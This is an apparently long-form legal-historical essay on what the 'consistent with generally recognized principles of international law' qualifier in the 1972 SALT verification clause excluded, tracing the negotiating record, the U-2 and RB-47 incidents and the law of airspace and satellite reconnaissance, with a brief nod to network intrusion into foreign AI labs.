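# What the international-law qualifier in the 1972 SALT agreements excluded from national technical means, and how it would apply to network intrusion into foreign AI labs

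## The 1972 verification clause and how its parts fit together

On 26 May 1972, in Moscow, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty) and the *Interim Agreement* on strategic offensive arms, which closed the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Under both agreements, each side was to check the other's compliance by "national technical means of verification" (NTM), meaning its own technical systems, such as satellites, radars and listening stations. Both also require each party to use its NTM "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law".

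Those eleven words are the qualifier. Neither agreement lists the collection methods that the qualifier rules out, so lawyers and officials have had to work out whether it allows spy planes, secret agents and hidden devices. The same problem would arise if states used similar words in agreements to limit artificial intelligence. A government that distrusted its rival might then want to check on the rival's AI labs (the companies and institutes that develop the most capable models) by breaking into their networks.

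### What the two agreements limited

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming nuclear missiles. The two governments feared that competing to build such defences would speed up the race in offensive missiles, so the ABM Treaty banned any defence of a whole country. It allowed each side two small defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Each area could have a radius of 150 kilometres, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles. A 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one. Neither side could develop, test or deploy ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. The treaty had no end date, but the United States withdrew from it on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

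The Interim Agreement froze offensive launchers for five years. When the Department of State (1972) submitted both texts to Nixon that June, it counted 1,054 American and about 1,618 Soviet land-based ICBM launchers, including those under construction. Neither side could start building more fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. The United States could have up to 710 submarine launchers and the Soviet Union up to 950, but each could reach its ceiling only by retiring older launchers.

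Most of these limits apply to large objects that stay in place or return to port, so they can be counted in satellite photographs. *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, mentions intensive research into verifying an agreement without access to the other side's territory. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* recounts from declassified files that by 1968 American analysts trusted their satellite photographs enough to state without qualification that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year. The United States wanted to ban mobile ICBMs because they would be hard to verify, but the Soviet Union refused, and the Interim Agreement did not cover them.

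### Why neither side sent inspectors

*The Faces of Verification* (Perry 1977), a conference paper by a RAND analyst, describes a deadlock that lasted from 1946 to 1970. The United States insisted on some form of on-site inspection in any arms agreement. The Soviet Union usually answered that inspection before general and complete disarmament was an excuse for espionage. A study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) treats the quarrel as one about the order of inspection and disarmament. Washington thought promises to disarm were empty without control, while Moscow thought checks on a state that had not yet disarmed were close to spying.

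The United States gave up its demand for inspections gradually. By Perry's account, some American arms control specialists argued as early as 1965 that the United States could verify limits on missile launchers from outside. In October 1967 Paul Warnke, then an assistant secretary of defense, publicly suggested that the country rely on its "own unilateral capability". After July 1968 Washington was privately ready to do so, but it kept asking for inspections until 1970, when the Soviet Union refused to discuss them further.

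Relying on each side's own intelligence collection let the negotiators avoid the question of inspectors. It did not resolve the Soviet complaint about espionage, because the satellites and listening posts that would verify the agreements were already intelligence systems. The verification clause therefore had to protect some of this collection without protecting all spying.

### The three paragraphs

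The clause is Article XII of the ABM Treaty. Article V of the Interim Agreement repeats it, changing only the name of the agreement.

Paragraph 1 opens with a purpose, "providing assurance of compliance", and then provides that each party "shall use" the NTM at its disposal in the manner that the qualifier describes. A summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes the parties as "entitled" to use their NTM. Both had gained an entitlement politically, but the text uses "shall", where an entitlement would use "may". The duty is probably to monitor lawfully if a state monitors at all, because it is hard to imagine either government complaining that the other had monitored it too little.

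In paragraph 2, each party promises not to interfere with the other's NTM "operating in accordance with paragraph 1 of this article". The Department of State told Nixon that this would protect, for example, a satellite in orbit that the United States used to verify the treaty. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, counts the two 1972 agreements as the first arms control agreements to protect monitoring satellites.

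Paragraph 3 forbids "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by NTM, but lets each side continue its current practices of construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul. On 20 May 1972, in a statement on covered facilities, the American delegation stressed the importance of Article V for submarines that were fitting out or at berth.

None of the three paragraphs defines NTM. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* found no definition in the accompanying protocols and understandings either, although the negotiators defined even types of radar in minute detail. In practice the term covers much more than satellites. Gleason and Riesbeck (2020), writing for the Aerospace Corporation's space policy centre, also count sensors on the ground, on aircraft and under water as NTM.

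### How a method earns protection

If one party is collecting information about the other's missiles, the other may want to jam, blind or shoot down the collector. Two tests, applied in order, determine whether Article XII forbids that.

The method must first be a national technical means of verification. "National" points to a system that belongs to the party itself rather than to an international inspectorate. "Technical" points to equipment rather than a person who observes and reports. "Of verification", read with the opening words on compliance, ties the system to checking this particular agreement. This last element is hard to apply because the same photograph can show whether a state is keeping a treaty and also help an enemy plan an attack. SIPRI notes that states reserve the right to interfere with military intelligence-gathering unrelated to their treaty obligations. It is unclear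 where that right begins when one satellite serves both purposes.

If the method is an NTM, its use must then satisfy the qualifier. The qualifier grammatically modifies the verb "use", so it applies to conduct rather than hardware. Using the same camera might satisfy the qualifier aboard a satellite but not aboard an aircraft that has entered foreign airspace without permission.

Paragraph 2 protects only methods that pass both tests, because it has no standard of its own and refers back to paragraph 1. The Department of State described Article XII as prohibiting intentional interference, and the treaty sends "unintended interference" to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, for discussion. Koplow (2014), in *An Inference about Interference*, reads this type of undertaking much more broadly. He argues that tests of anti-satellite weapons already break it, because the debris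 would sooner or later interfere with NTM satellites. Even on his reading, the system interfered with must be one that the clause protects.

The treaty gives nobody the power to rule on whether a method passes the clause's tests, and the Commission can only consider questions and exchange information. Each government therefore applies the tests itself, at least at first. Perry saw the danger that the Soviet Union could redefine which means were permissible and so deprive an American system of whatever protection the clause had given it.

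Paragraph 3 also mentions NTM but leaves out paragraph 2's words "operating in accordance with paragraph 1". Taken literally, it would forbid a state to hide its missile silos even from an aircraft that was overhead illegally, although the state could interfere with that aircraft without breaking paragraph 2. The omission might be deliberate, because hiding something from one collector usually hides it from all of them, and a ban on concealment only from lawful collectors would be hard to apply.

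There is, however, decent evidence against the literal reading. In its summary of Article V of the Interim Agreement, the Department of State referred first to NTM operating in accordance with international law and then wrote that "deliberate concealment from, such means is prohibited". The phrase "such means" carries the qualifier into paragraph 3. SIPRI likewise treats freedom from interference and freedom from concealment as a single protection, which a method loses if the other side does not recognize it as a legitimate NTM. Paragraph 3 probably assumes lawful collection without repeating the requirement, but the text does not settle the question.

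### The law that the qualifier brings in

The qualifier refers to law that already exists outside the agreements and adds no rules of its own. Two parts of that law matter most here.

Territorial sovereignty is a state's exclusive authority over its land, its territorial waters and the airspace above them. *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold War* (Chesterman, 2006) takes the basic rule from the 1927 *Lotus* case, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it. Entering or using another state's territory without permission breaks that rule.

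The legality of collection therefore depends largely on where a state's territory ends. Territorial waters may now extend up to twelve nautical miles from the coast. The 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation confirms that a state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its land and territorial waters, and it bars state aircraft from flying there without authorization. On the high seas, beyond any state's territorial waters, Chesterman finds no comparable restriction on collecting information. Two ships recording the same signals with identical antennas can therefore be in different legal positions because one is a few miles closer to shore.

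Customary international law is unwritten law that forms when states generally behave in a certain way and accept that the law requires or allows them to. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*, which *Antisatellite Weapons and International Law* describes as a "sense of legal obligation". Both the behavior and the acceptance are necessary. For example, heads of government congratulate one another on national holidays, but this isn't customary law because no one thinks the law requires it.

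Custom matters to the qualifier because "generally recognized principles" refers to what states at large accept, much of which is not in any treaty between the two parties. But most states spy while condemning others for it, so, as Chesterman observes, practice and *opinio juris* seem to conflict. Because the qualifier depends on general recognition, its meaning is clear for aircraft in foreign airspace but much less clear for peacetime espionage, the secret collection of another state's protected information outside armed conflict.

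### What follows when a method fails

Failure can have three different legal results, and discussions of the clause tend to run them together.

If "shall use" imposes a duty to act lawfully, a state that uses a real NTM unlawfully breaches both the arms control agreement and the general rule it has broken, such as the rule on sovereignty. The American government evidently did not expect to commit such a breach. The Department of State assured Nixon that paragraph 1 required no change in "current operating practices and procedures" for the systems the United States would use as NTM. That assurance is good evidence of how the United States understood its own obligations, but rather weak evidence of what the Soviet Union had accepted.

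A state may lose protection for an NTM that it operates unlawfully, because that NTM is not "operating in accordance with paragraph 1". The other party can then interfere with it without breaking the non-interference undertaking. This holds even if NTI's word "entitled" is right and paragraph 1 imposes no duty, because it depends only on the undertaking's cross-reference to that paragraph. General law still limits what one state may do to another's property, however, and SIPRI compares an attack on a satellite to firing on a ship in international waters.

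Alternatively, the activity may fall outside the clause altogether. If a method is not an NTM, Article XII neither protects nor forbids it, because the article requires each party to use NTM but does not say that a party may use nothing else. A promise by two rival powers to give up every other kind of intelligence would surely have needed plainer words, although the Department of State's statement that verification "is to be accomplished by national technical means" could suggest a closed list. The activity must then be judged under general international law, and *International Law and Intelligence Collection* (2011) concludes that the answer depends on where the spying takes place and by what method.

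On the most natural reading, the clause protects neither an agent, meaning a person who secretly gathers information for a foreign state, nor a spy plane in another country's airspace, though different words may exclude them. The agent seems to be excluded by "technical", a word that Perry traces to the Soviet side. If so, the clause has no bearing on whether sending agents is lawful, and the qualifier is never applied to them. The aircraft is plainly technical, so only the qualifier can exclude it.

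If the qualifier excluded agents too, the two governments would in effect have agreed in 1972 that peacetime espionage violates generally recognized principles of international law. That would be a far larger concession than leaving spies out of a clause about machines. Whether the qualifier or the word "technical" excludes agents also determines where to look for a precedent on network intrusion, a state's unauthorized entry into a computer system to collect information. An intrusion that a state carries out remotely, with its own equipment and software, can reasonably be called "technical", so whether the clause covers it would depend on the qualifier, as it does for the aircraft.

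## What the negotiators agreed and what they left undefined

The strategic arms talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, and by March 1972 the two delegations had a joint draft whose Article XII contained the qualifier in its final form. They had not agreed on what it covered. Major Harold Coyle followed the talks for the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran American spy satellites. He wrote in the NRO's *A Relevant Issue for SALT VII, Helsinki* (1972) that there had been "no specific discussion at the talks" of what national means consisted of, or of which international law was generally recognized.

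The evidence on those two points therefore consists of internal American papers, a few reported Soviet remarks and the text of a clarifying statement that the American delegation planned but never made. Some of these sources are much stronger evidence about a treaty than others.

### How lawyers weigh a drafting record

The standard rules for interpreting treaties are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The convention did not bind either government in 1972 because it did not enter into force until 1980. The Soviet Union joined in 1986, and the United States has signed but never ratified it. International courts nevertheless treat Articles 31 and 32 as statements of customary law, which makes those articles a fair guide to a 1972 agreement.

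Under Article 31, an interpreter reads a treaty's words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. "Context" covers only the treaty's own text, agreements that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty, and documents that one party made and the others accepted as related to it. The interpreter also considers later agreements about meaning, and later practice if it shows that the parties agree on the meaning. A term has a special meaning if the parties intended one, but whoever relies on a special meaning must prove it.

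Article 32 also lets an interpreter consult the treaty's preparatory work and the circumstances in which the parties concluded it. The interpreter may use these to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, but may use them to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to an absurd result.

The convention does not define preparatory work. Lawyers mostly look for drafts and statements that the negotiators exchanged, because these can show what both sides intended. A secret memo can be excellent evidence of what one government thought, but the other government cannot have agreed to something it never saw. Most of the evidence on the 1972 clause is of this weaker, one-sided kind.

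### Why the clause does not mention satellites

American officials had considered speaking openly about satellites before the talks began. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Impact of SALT Ratification on NRP*, a set of notes for an interagency meeting, traces the discussion from September 1968. That month Ambassador Charles Bohlen circulated a paper from the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). The paper would have let the delegates say "information-gathering satellites" when they discussed national means, and it argued for admitting that the United States had them. A week later an interagency committee decided that the proposed agreement would not explicitly mention satellites.

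In May 1969 the steering committee preparing for the talks approved the paper as guidance. The delegation could now tell the Soviets that "national means of verification" included information-gathering satellites, but it could not reveal how well they worked. In its first consultations with NATO allies, the United States was to define the phrase as referring "primarily" to satellites. Both "included" and "primarily" left room for other systems.

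The delegates probably made little use of this permission. In July 1969 Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, told them to avoid any reference to specific intelligence sources and methods, however innocuous. As ratification approached, the officials who compiled the notes were still trying to find out how much the subject had come up in informal conversation at the talks. They wrote that the two sides had tacitly agreed not to make the term explicit.

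In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, proposed an open satellite system solely to verify the agreement. According to The Space Review, Paine argued that neither country would then have to disclose its secret reconnaissance programs. An agreement could have named and protected the open system, which would have made a definition easy. The government did not adopt the idea, and when NASA later wanted to reopen it, the NRO's staff objected that an early agreement would leave no time to build the satellite.

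The Soviets also wanted secrecy. In *Strategic Arms Limitation and Intelligence*, a speech to the National War College in October 1971, Helms said they were very anxious that nobody discuss satellite reconnaissance, although they had launched about three times as many reconnaissance satellites as the United States the year before. They would not agree explicitly to anything that some might see as infringing territorial sovereignty, so a treaty would refer to national technical means that operated "within the generally accepted principles of international law". Helms was confident that both governments would know what this meant.

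His confidence is decent evidence that both governments understood the phrase to include satellites, but he was talking only about satellites, so it is hard to treat it as evidence about anything else. Of human sources, Helms said that luck played too large a part for him to promise the President that agents would be an important means of verification. He added that the Soviets could never be sure the United States had no agent in a position to report cheating, and that this would help to discourage it. He evidently expected the CIA to keep running agents after an agreement, but did not expect the agreement to depend on them.

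### What the Soviets called espionage

An internal NRO paper of June 1970 stated the American view of agents more directly. The United States did not count "classical intelligence collection operations" as national means and assumed the Soviet Union did not either.

That assumption had some basis. According to Perry, the Soviets made clear in 1970 that they would distinguish permissible "national means" from "espionage". They never put the distinction into treaty language. The only example Perry reports is their informal description of flights by the U-2, the American high-altitude spy plane, as espionage.

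The American and Soviet distinctions sound alike but classify the U-2 differently. The American one separates older kinds of spying, such as the use of agents, from collection by technical systems, which presumably include the U-2 because it carries cameras. The Soviet one groups the U-2 with spies. So the two governments probably agreed that national means did not include agents, and the word "technical" expresses that agreement fairly well. The record shows no such agreement about the U-2, so its exclusion still depends on the international-law qualifier.

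Nobody established why the Soviets objected to the U-2. Perry thought they may have objected either to the flight through the atmosphere over their territory or to the detail of the pictures. If the objection was to the flight, a satellite could carry any camera without becoming an espionage device. If it was to the detail, a satellite would be acceptable only as long as its pictures remained less detailed than the U-2's.

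The second explanation would have been awkward for the United States because, according to The Space Review, its GAMBIT satellites, which first flew in 1963, already took photographs roughly equivalent to the U-2's. Perry thought the Soviets might have believed otherwise in 1970–1972. The gap between American performance and Soviet expectations also worried William Harris, a RAND analyst who wrote a classified draft for ACDA in about 1976. In *Breakout Part I*, Harris put the resolution of the best American satellite photographs at about half a foot, against an estimated three feet for the best Soviet ones. He asked at what resolution observation became espionage.

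International law did not settle his question, which is a reason to prefer the first explanation when reading the treaty. States had a well-known rule about entering foreign airspace but none about how detailed a photograph could be. A Soviet complaint about detail would have had to rest on a broader principle, such as that spying is unlawful from any height. The Soviet writer G. Zhukov had argued this in 1960, before the Soviet Union had working reconnaissance satellites. But the qualifier requires generally recognized principles, and it is hard to see how a limit on resolution could have met that standard.

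The American delegation, in Perry's words, "did not inquire too closely" into the Soviet position. He does not explain why, but if the Soviets had answered that the detail was the problem, the Americans would have had to dispute the point without revealing what their satellites could do.

The U-2 remark is better evidence than the NRO's paper in one way, because one side said it to the other. But it is second-hand, and Perry, writing seven years later, did not name the speaker or the occasion. The remark can confirm that the Soviet Union put the U-2 outside the permitted means. The Soviets gave no reason, so it cannot show that the United States accepted one.

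Later in 1970 the delegations moved closer to agreement on protecting national technical means. The Space Review quotes an American account of informal discussions in the round that ended on 18 December. It described an implied "understanding" that neither side would interfere with national means, and another that neither would deliberately conceal anything beyond what its established construction practices allowed. It also noted a Soviet "desire to protect their own satellite capability". The Soviet Union had tested anti-satellite weapons that October. French press reports of interference with an American satellite had alarmed NATO allies, who worried that the agreement might lack a non-interference clause, but the NRO had no sign that anyone had interfered with its satellites.

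Those two understandings correspond to paragraphs 2 and 3 of Article XII. The quoted account does not mention the qualifier in paragraph 1. Ten months later, Helms could predict the qualifier's wording almost exactly, so it may have entered the drafts in between, although a short summary could also have left it out.

### Where the words came from

Perry writes in his conference paper that the phrase "existing means of detection" entered the discussions of a nuclear test ban in 1961 and became "national technical means" in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The second claim is wrong, because the phrase "national technical means" does not appear in the 1963 treaty. Its five articles ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water and deal with amendment, ratification, withdrawal and languages. None of them mentions verification.

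Perry may have been thinking of language diplomats used in the talks. A few months later, in *Breakout Warning*, a classified report for ACDA, Perry (1977) wrote that "technical" was not a regular part of early discussions. American officials were still writing plain "national means" in their instructions in March 1972.

The mistake matters because a phrase that had been in an important treaty for nine years might already have had a settled meaning. Without that history, an interpreter has only the words' ordinary meaning and whatever the two sides intended in 1972.

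In the classified report, Perry took "technical" to exclude non-technical means, by which he meant "classical espionage", and remarked that both countries spied anyway. He called this reading an inference, and the word's origin supports it. If the Soviets introduced "technical", as his conference paper says, and in 1970 were also separating national means from espionage, they had an obvious reason to want a word that excluded agents. The Americans had no reason to resist, since they did not count agents as national means either.

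It is less certain who wrote the qualifier. Neither Coyle nor Perry attributes it to one side. It more likely came from the Soviets, or from Americans trying to satisfy them, because Helms connected the wording to Soviet sensitivity about sovereignty and the Americans later wanted to add a statement limiting its effect. They would have had less need for that statement if they had written the qualifier for their own purposes. This evidence is circumstantial, however, and an American could have suggested the words as a way for Moscow to accept satellites without naming them.

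Which side drafted the qualifier would probably not change the legal result. Lawyers sometimes read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but the Vienna Convention contains no such rule, and the idea is weak when both sides negotiated and signed the text.

### The statement that the Americans withheld

Since nobody had defined national means or the relevant law, the American delegation planned to put an interpretive statement into the record. According to Coyle's memo for the National Reconnaissance Office, the statement would have repeated paragraph 1 and added that the obligation "will not require changes from current operating practices and procedures" in the use of national technical means.

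The proposed statement opened with the words "It is agreed", although only the Americans would have made it. The plan depended on the Soviets staying silent, which working-level members of their delegation had agreed to do. If the plan had been carried out, the United States would have had a respectable argument under Article 31 that whatever it was doing in 1972 satisfied the qualifier. The Soviets would have known the text beforehand, heard it at the table and let it pass, which would have been strong evidence that they accepted it.

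On 2 February 1972 the Soviets changed their position. If the Americans made the statement, the Soviets would reply that Article XII was adequate as it stood and that each side should use its national means consistently with international law. They would add that paragraph 1 needed no clarification if the United States was acting legally. Coyle was paraphrasing, so little can be inferred from the exact words.

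The last point in this reply is true, but it doesn't establish what international law allowed or whether current practice complied with it. The American statement would have treated current practice as lawful. The Soviets were willing to say only that it could continue if it was lawful, and they did not say whether it was. They could therefore accept American satellites for the time being and keep the option of objecting to a particular system later.

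This position was useful to the Soviet Union, but it was also reasonable. The phrase "current operating practices" came without a list, and the Americans would not have supplied one. Some American practices may have been very hard to defend. Harris quotes a press report that American submarines had monitored Soviet weapon tests from inside Soviet territorial waters, and also mentions that the CIA intercepted communications inside the Soviet Union. If such operations were under way in 1972, a Soviet delegation that let the statement pass might have seemed to approve them without knowing what they were. The secrecy that kept satellites out of the treaty also made it hard to agree on what else was lawful.

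The treaty text gives some support to the Soviet side of this exchange. Paragraph 3, on concealment, exempts current practices for building missile sites and submarines, and the withheld statement would have given monitoring nearly the same exemption. The negotiators therefore knew how to protect existing practices, but they did not protect existing monitoring methods. An interpreter who reads paragraph 1 in context could reasonably conclude that a method does not satisfy the qualifier merely because a party was using it in 1972.

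Paragraph 3 needed an express exception because its ban on concealment might otherwise catch ordinary building work, such as putting a roof over a submarine under construction. Paragraph 1 only requires the parties to follow law that already applied to them, so its drafters may have thought an exception unnecessary. The comparison with paragraph 3 weakens the claim that all existing practice was acceptable, but it does not show that any particular practice was unlawful.

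The Soviet reply divided the American government. According to Coyle, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an agreed statement that current practices were legal, but would accept a unilateral one if the Soviets stayed silent. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted a formal statement in the record. ACDA, the State Department and the CIA wanted no formal statement, but said that if the delegation made one, it should apply to both agreements.

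Coyle does not report their reasons. Those who opposed the statement may have seen that it could now do harm. If the Americans claimed that their practices were lawful and the Soviets replied as promised, the Soviets would be on record as openly refusing to accept the claim. A later interpreter could use that exchange to show that the parties had not agreed. Without a statement, the United States could still argue from the text.

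Coyle recorded speculation that, without a statement, the Soviets might one day challenge the satellites or the American ground stations in third countries.

On 23 March 1972, a week after Coyle's memo, President Nixon instructed the delegation not to make "the proposed statement on operation of national means of verification" in the next round. The State Department has since published his instructions, *National Security Decision Memorandum 158*.

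The delegation had other ways to record an interpretation, and the same instructions called for using them on other subjects. The delegation was to propose an agreed summary of interpretations, which the heads of both delegations would initial and the public could read. It was also to state, whether or not the Soviets agreed, that a large Soviet build-up could justify American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. If the Soviets asked, it could explain that the ban on space-based missile defences did not cover early-warning satellites. On the legality of monitoring, Nixon chose to leave even the American view out of the record. The plan to make the summary public may have been another reason to avoid the subject, since a sentence about current practices would have invited questions about what they were.

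The episode establishes only that the two governments discussed whether to treat existing practice as lawful and did not agree to do so. That makes it hard to use American or Soviet practice in 1972 as a list of what the qualifier permits. Nixon's order does not show that the United States had changed its mind about the law, nor does the Soviet reply show that the Soviet Union thought American monitoring illegal.

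### What the Senate heard

Less than three months later, on 10 June 1972, the Department of State sent Nixon its explanation of the ABM Treaty to pass on to the Senate. In it, the department gave an assurance that paragraph 1 required no change in current operating practices, using almost the same words as the sentence Nixon had told the delegation to withhold.

Soviet silence about the letter would be weak evidence of acceptance, even though the letter was not secret and the Soviets could have objected to it. Governments do not normally have to answer what another government tells its own legislature, and the Soviets had already given their answer on 2 February. The United States also did not present the letter to them as a document related to the treaty, which Article 31 would require before the letter became part of the treaty's context.

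In *Breakout Warning*, Perry wrote that unilateral interpretations of the agreements have no weight. This is slightly too strong, because one side's interpretation can count if the other accepts it. American officials soon ran into this problem. Perry's conference paper quotes James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, answering a senator who thought Soviet changes to their missiles were a clear violation. Schlesinger said the United States could allege a violation of its own interpretation of its own unilateral statement, but "I am not sure what binding force that has on the Soviets".

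The letter's other claim, that Article XII would protect a satellite in orbit, is much more secure because it does not depend on the letter. The treaty provided for no inspectors, so its main limits would have been nearly impossible to verify if national technical means did not include satellites. A good-faith reading in light of the treaty's purpose has to avoid that result. The circumstances of 1972 also support this reading, since both governments had operated reconnaissance satellites for years and wanted to keep them safe.

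The American government remained uneasy about saying so. On 16 June, six days after the letter, Helms reminded the heads of the intelligence agencies that the rules on disclosure had not changed. According to a covering note from the National Reconnaissance Office (1972), he did this even though Nixon had referred openly to satellites when he sent the agreements to Congress.

Harris thought the protection of satellites was fragile. The Soviets had accepted a United Nations resolution which said that states must explore and use outer space in accordance with international law, but in his view they had not given up Zhukov's argument that international law forbade spying from space. The qualifier could let them keep that argument under the treaty too. If another country found out how good American photographs were and complained, Moscow might feel obliged to declare that the satellites were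 conducting espionage and that the treaty did not protect them.

Harris was right that the words left this argument open, but he gave too little weight to the treaty's purpose. He also cited a Soviet source that weakens his argument. In September 1974, G. A. Trofimenko wrote in the journal of the Soviet institute for the study of the United States that verification by national means meant verification "primarily by satellite, but also by other technical observation systems". One scholar's article does not bind a government, and it is not the kind of joint practice that counts under Article 31. But it matches what the Americans had told their NATO allies and the Senate, and it comes from the Soviet side, whose agreement is harder to document. Trofimenko's "other technical observation systems" are as undefined as the treaty's own phrase, and the sentence Harris quotes does not indicate whether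 such a system could operate inside the other country's territory or airspace.

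## Aircraft in national airspace and observation from outside it

A U-2 at about 20 kilometres and a reconnaissance satellite at more than 150 could photograph the same Soviet missile site, and by the mid-1960s the satellite's picture was about as good. Both governments came to treat the U-2 flight as a violation of the Soviet border, but each came to tolerate the other's satellites. The law on aircraft was already clear when the dispute began. The law on satellites took longer to settle, and what settled it is still debatable.

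### The rule on airspace

From about 1901, lawyers argued over whether the air above a country should be free, like the high seas, or belong to the state below. The First World War convinced governments that their security depended on controlling the air above them, according to Fedele's *Peacetime Reconnaissance from Air Space and Outer Space* (1965). The 1919 Paris Convention settled the argument in favour of sovereignty, and Article 1 of the Chicago Convention repeats its rule in nearly the same words.

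Article 3 of the Chicago Convention bans state aircraft from flying over another state's territory without its permission, which may be given "by special agreement or otherwise". It defines state aircraft as those used in military, customs and police services. The ban applies whatever the flight's purpose, so a military transport taking a short cut violates it just as a spy plane does. Leaving off the military markings does not exempt an aircraft. *Legalities of Spying From Satellites and High Altitude Balloons* (Galliford, 2024) applies the same restriction to covert aircraft that do not look like state aircraft.

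The Soviet Union did not join the Chicago Convention until 1970, so in 1960 it could not accuse the United States of breaking Article 3 and relied on customary law instead. Its Air Code of 1935 claimed "full and exclusive sovereignty" over Soviet airspace, and no other state seems ever to have disputed the claim. By 1972 both governments were bound by the convention as well as the customary rule. Sovereignty over national airspace is probably as strong a candidate as any for a generally recognized principle of international law.

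In 1986 the International Court of Justice applied the customary rule to reconnaissance. It found that American flights over Nicaragua had violated that country's sovereignty, although the United States said it was protecting its own security and that of Nicaragua's neighbours.

### The U-2 and the missing protest

On 1 May 1960 a Soviet rocket brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk, apparently without warning. The pilot, Francis Gary Powers, parachuted to the ground, and a Soviet court sentenced him to ten years for espionage. The US State Department first claimed that the plane had crossed the border by accident. The US government then admitted that it had sent the plane to collect intelligence and had been making such flights for about four years.

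Lissitzyn (1962), in *Some Legal Implications of the U-2 and RB-47 Incidents*, draws his main evidence from the US response to the downing of the U-2. The United States did not protest against the shooting, the pilot's trial or his sentence, although it invariably protested when Soviet forces shot down its military aircraft over the high seas. It also did not argue that a plane at 60,000 feet or more was above Soviet airspace, an obvious argument because neither the Chicago Convention nor Soviet law specified how high national airspace went. By not making that argument, it implied that Soviet sovereignty reached at least that high.

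President Kennedy's statements support this. During the election campaign, he said that the flights "were not in accordance with international law". In January 1961, when he announced that they would not resume, he described them as "penetrating the air space of the Soviet Union".

At the United Nations Security Council, the Soviet Union accused the United States of "aggressive acts". The American delegation pointed to Soviet secrecy, the danger of surprise attack and the Soviet Union's own spies, but did not claim a legal right to fly over Soviet territory. The Council rejected the Soviet draft resolution by seven votes to two, with two abstentions. It then passed a different resolution, with no votes against, asking all members to respect each other's sovereignty.

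The first vote shows only that most members would not call a single unarmed plane's flight an act of aggression, and they could still have thought it unlawful. By Lissitzyn's count, at least seven of the eleven members, including both superpowers, recognized Soviet sovereignty at the U-2's altitude. Three others (China, France and Italy) played down sovereignty over airspace because space vehicles were already passing above everyone's territory.

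One possible justification was self-defence, which the UN Charter preserves. Fedele, a US Air Force lawyer, took up the question because critics said that American surveillance flights over Cuba during and after the 1962 missile crisis had violated Cuban sovereignty. Even if self-defence could excuse a flight in such a crisis, it would be a poor basis for verifying the 1972 agreements, because verification was to be routine and continuous and was meant to reassure each side that there was no emergency.

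### What the Soviet Union objected to

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, met President Charles de Gaulle in Paris on 15 May 1960, just before a summit there. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of the Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and the President* (1960) includes a prepared statement accusing the United States of violating "universally recognized norms of international law". Khrushchev would attend the summit only if the United States acknowledged that it had violated Soviet sovereignty, condemned the flights, punished those responsible and withdrew its threat to continue.

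Although the statement also contains repeated complaints about espionage, the United States could have met all of Khrushchev's conditions and continued to collect intelligence from outside Soviet borders. When de Gaulle remarked that every country gathered intelligence, Khrushchev agreed, but said that there were limits and that "there are legal means of gathering intelligence", such as ambassadors reporting what they come across.

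Lissitzyn reached a similar conclusion from the public record. The Soviet Union complained about the violation of its frontier, and he found no case where it had protested on legal grounds against observation by aircraft over the high seas. This helps with the question Perry left open about the Soviet remark during SALT, whether the U-2 was espionage because of where it flew or because of how much it could see. In 1960 the Soviet Union's formal demands were about where it flew.

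### The RB-47

A second incident, on 1 July 1960, raised the question of observation from outside national airspace. Soviet aircraft shot down an American RB-47, a military plane similar to a bomber, off the Soviet Union's northern coast. The United States said the plane had been making electromagnetic observations over the Barents Sea and had never come within thirty miles of the coast. The Soviet Union said the plane had entered the airspace over Soviet territorial waters and disobeyed an order to land.

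The United States protested this time and demanded the release of the two survivors, whom the Soviet Union held until January 1961. It also proposed that a fact-finding commission or the International Court of Justice examine the dispute. Nine members of the Security Council voted for the proposal, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. The United States had made no comparable offer over the U-2, where it had admitted the facts and would probably have lost on the law.

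The two governments disagreed about where the RB-47 had been, not about the rule. No member of the Council claimed a right to shoot down a foreign aircraft over the high seas, even a military one on reconnaissance close to the coast. Several delegates thought such flights unwise. The British delegate defended them as lawful and said Soviet aircraft made them too. In a similar debate in 1954, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, had called it absurd to suggest that he was defending a right to shoot down aircraft over the high seas.

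The Soviet Union relied on the same rule for one of its own planes. In February 1961, about eighty miles off the Algerian coast, a French fighter fired warning shots at an airliner carrying Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet head of state. The Soviet government protested that "the generally accepted norms of international law" gave aircraft freedom of flight over the high seas, and France expressed regret.

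The wording of these Soviet complaints is close to that of the 1972 qualifier. Within a year the Soviet government had publicly appealed to "universally recognized" norms against aircraft that entered its airspace and to "generally accepted" norms in favour of aircraft over the high seas. These were stock diplomatic phrases, so they are weak evidence of who drafted the qualifier, but they are better evidence of what a Soviet official would have understood by it, at least for aircraft.

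### The Soviet case against satellites

Satellites raised two separate legal questions. The first was whether a satellite in orbit was inside the airspace of the country below. The second was whether, if it was outside that airspace, it could lawfully observe the country.

The first question caused little trouble. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, both superpowers' spacecraft passed over other countries, including each other's, and those countries' governments did not protest. Almost all Soviet legal writers accepted that sovereignty had, or should have, an upper limit, although they did not say where. Soraghan's *Reconnaissance Satellites*, written in 1967, reports the common view that this lack of protest had made free passage in orbit a customary rule.

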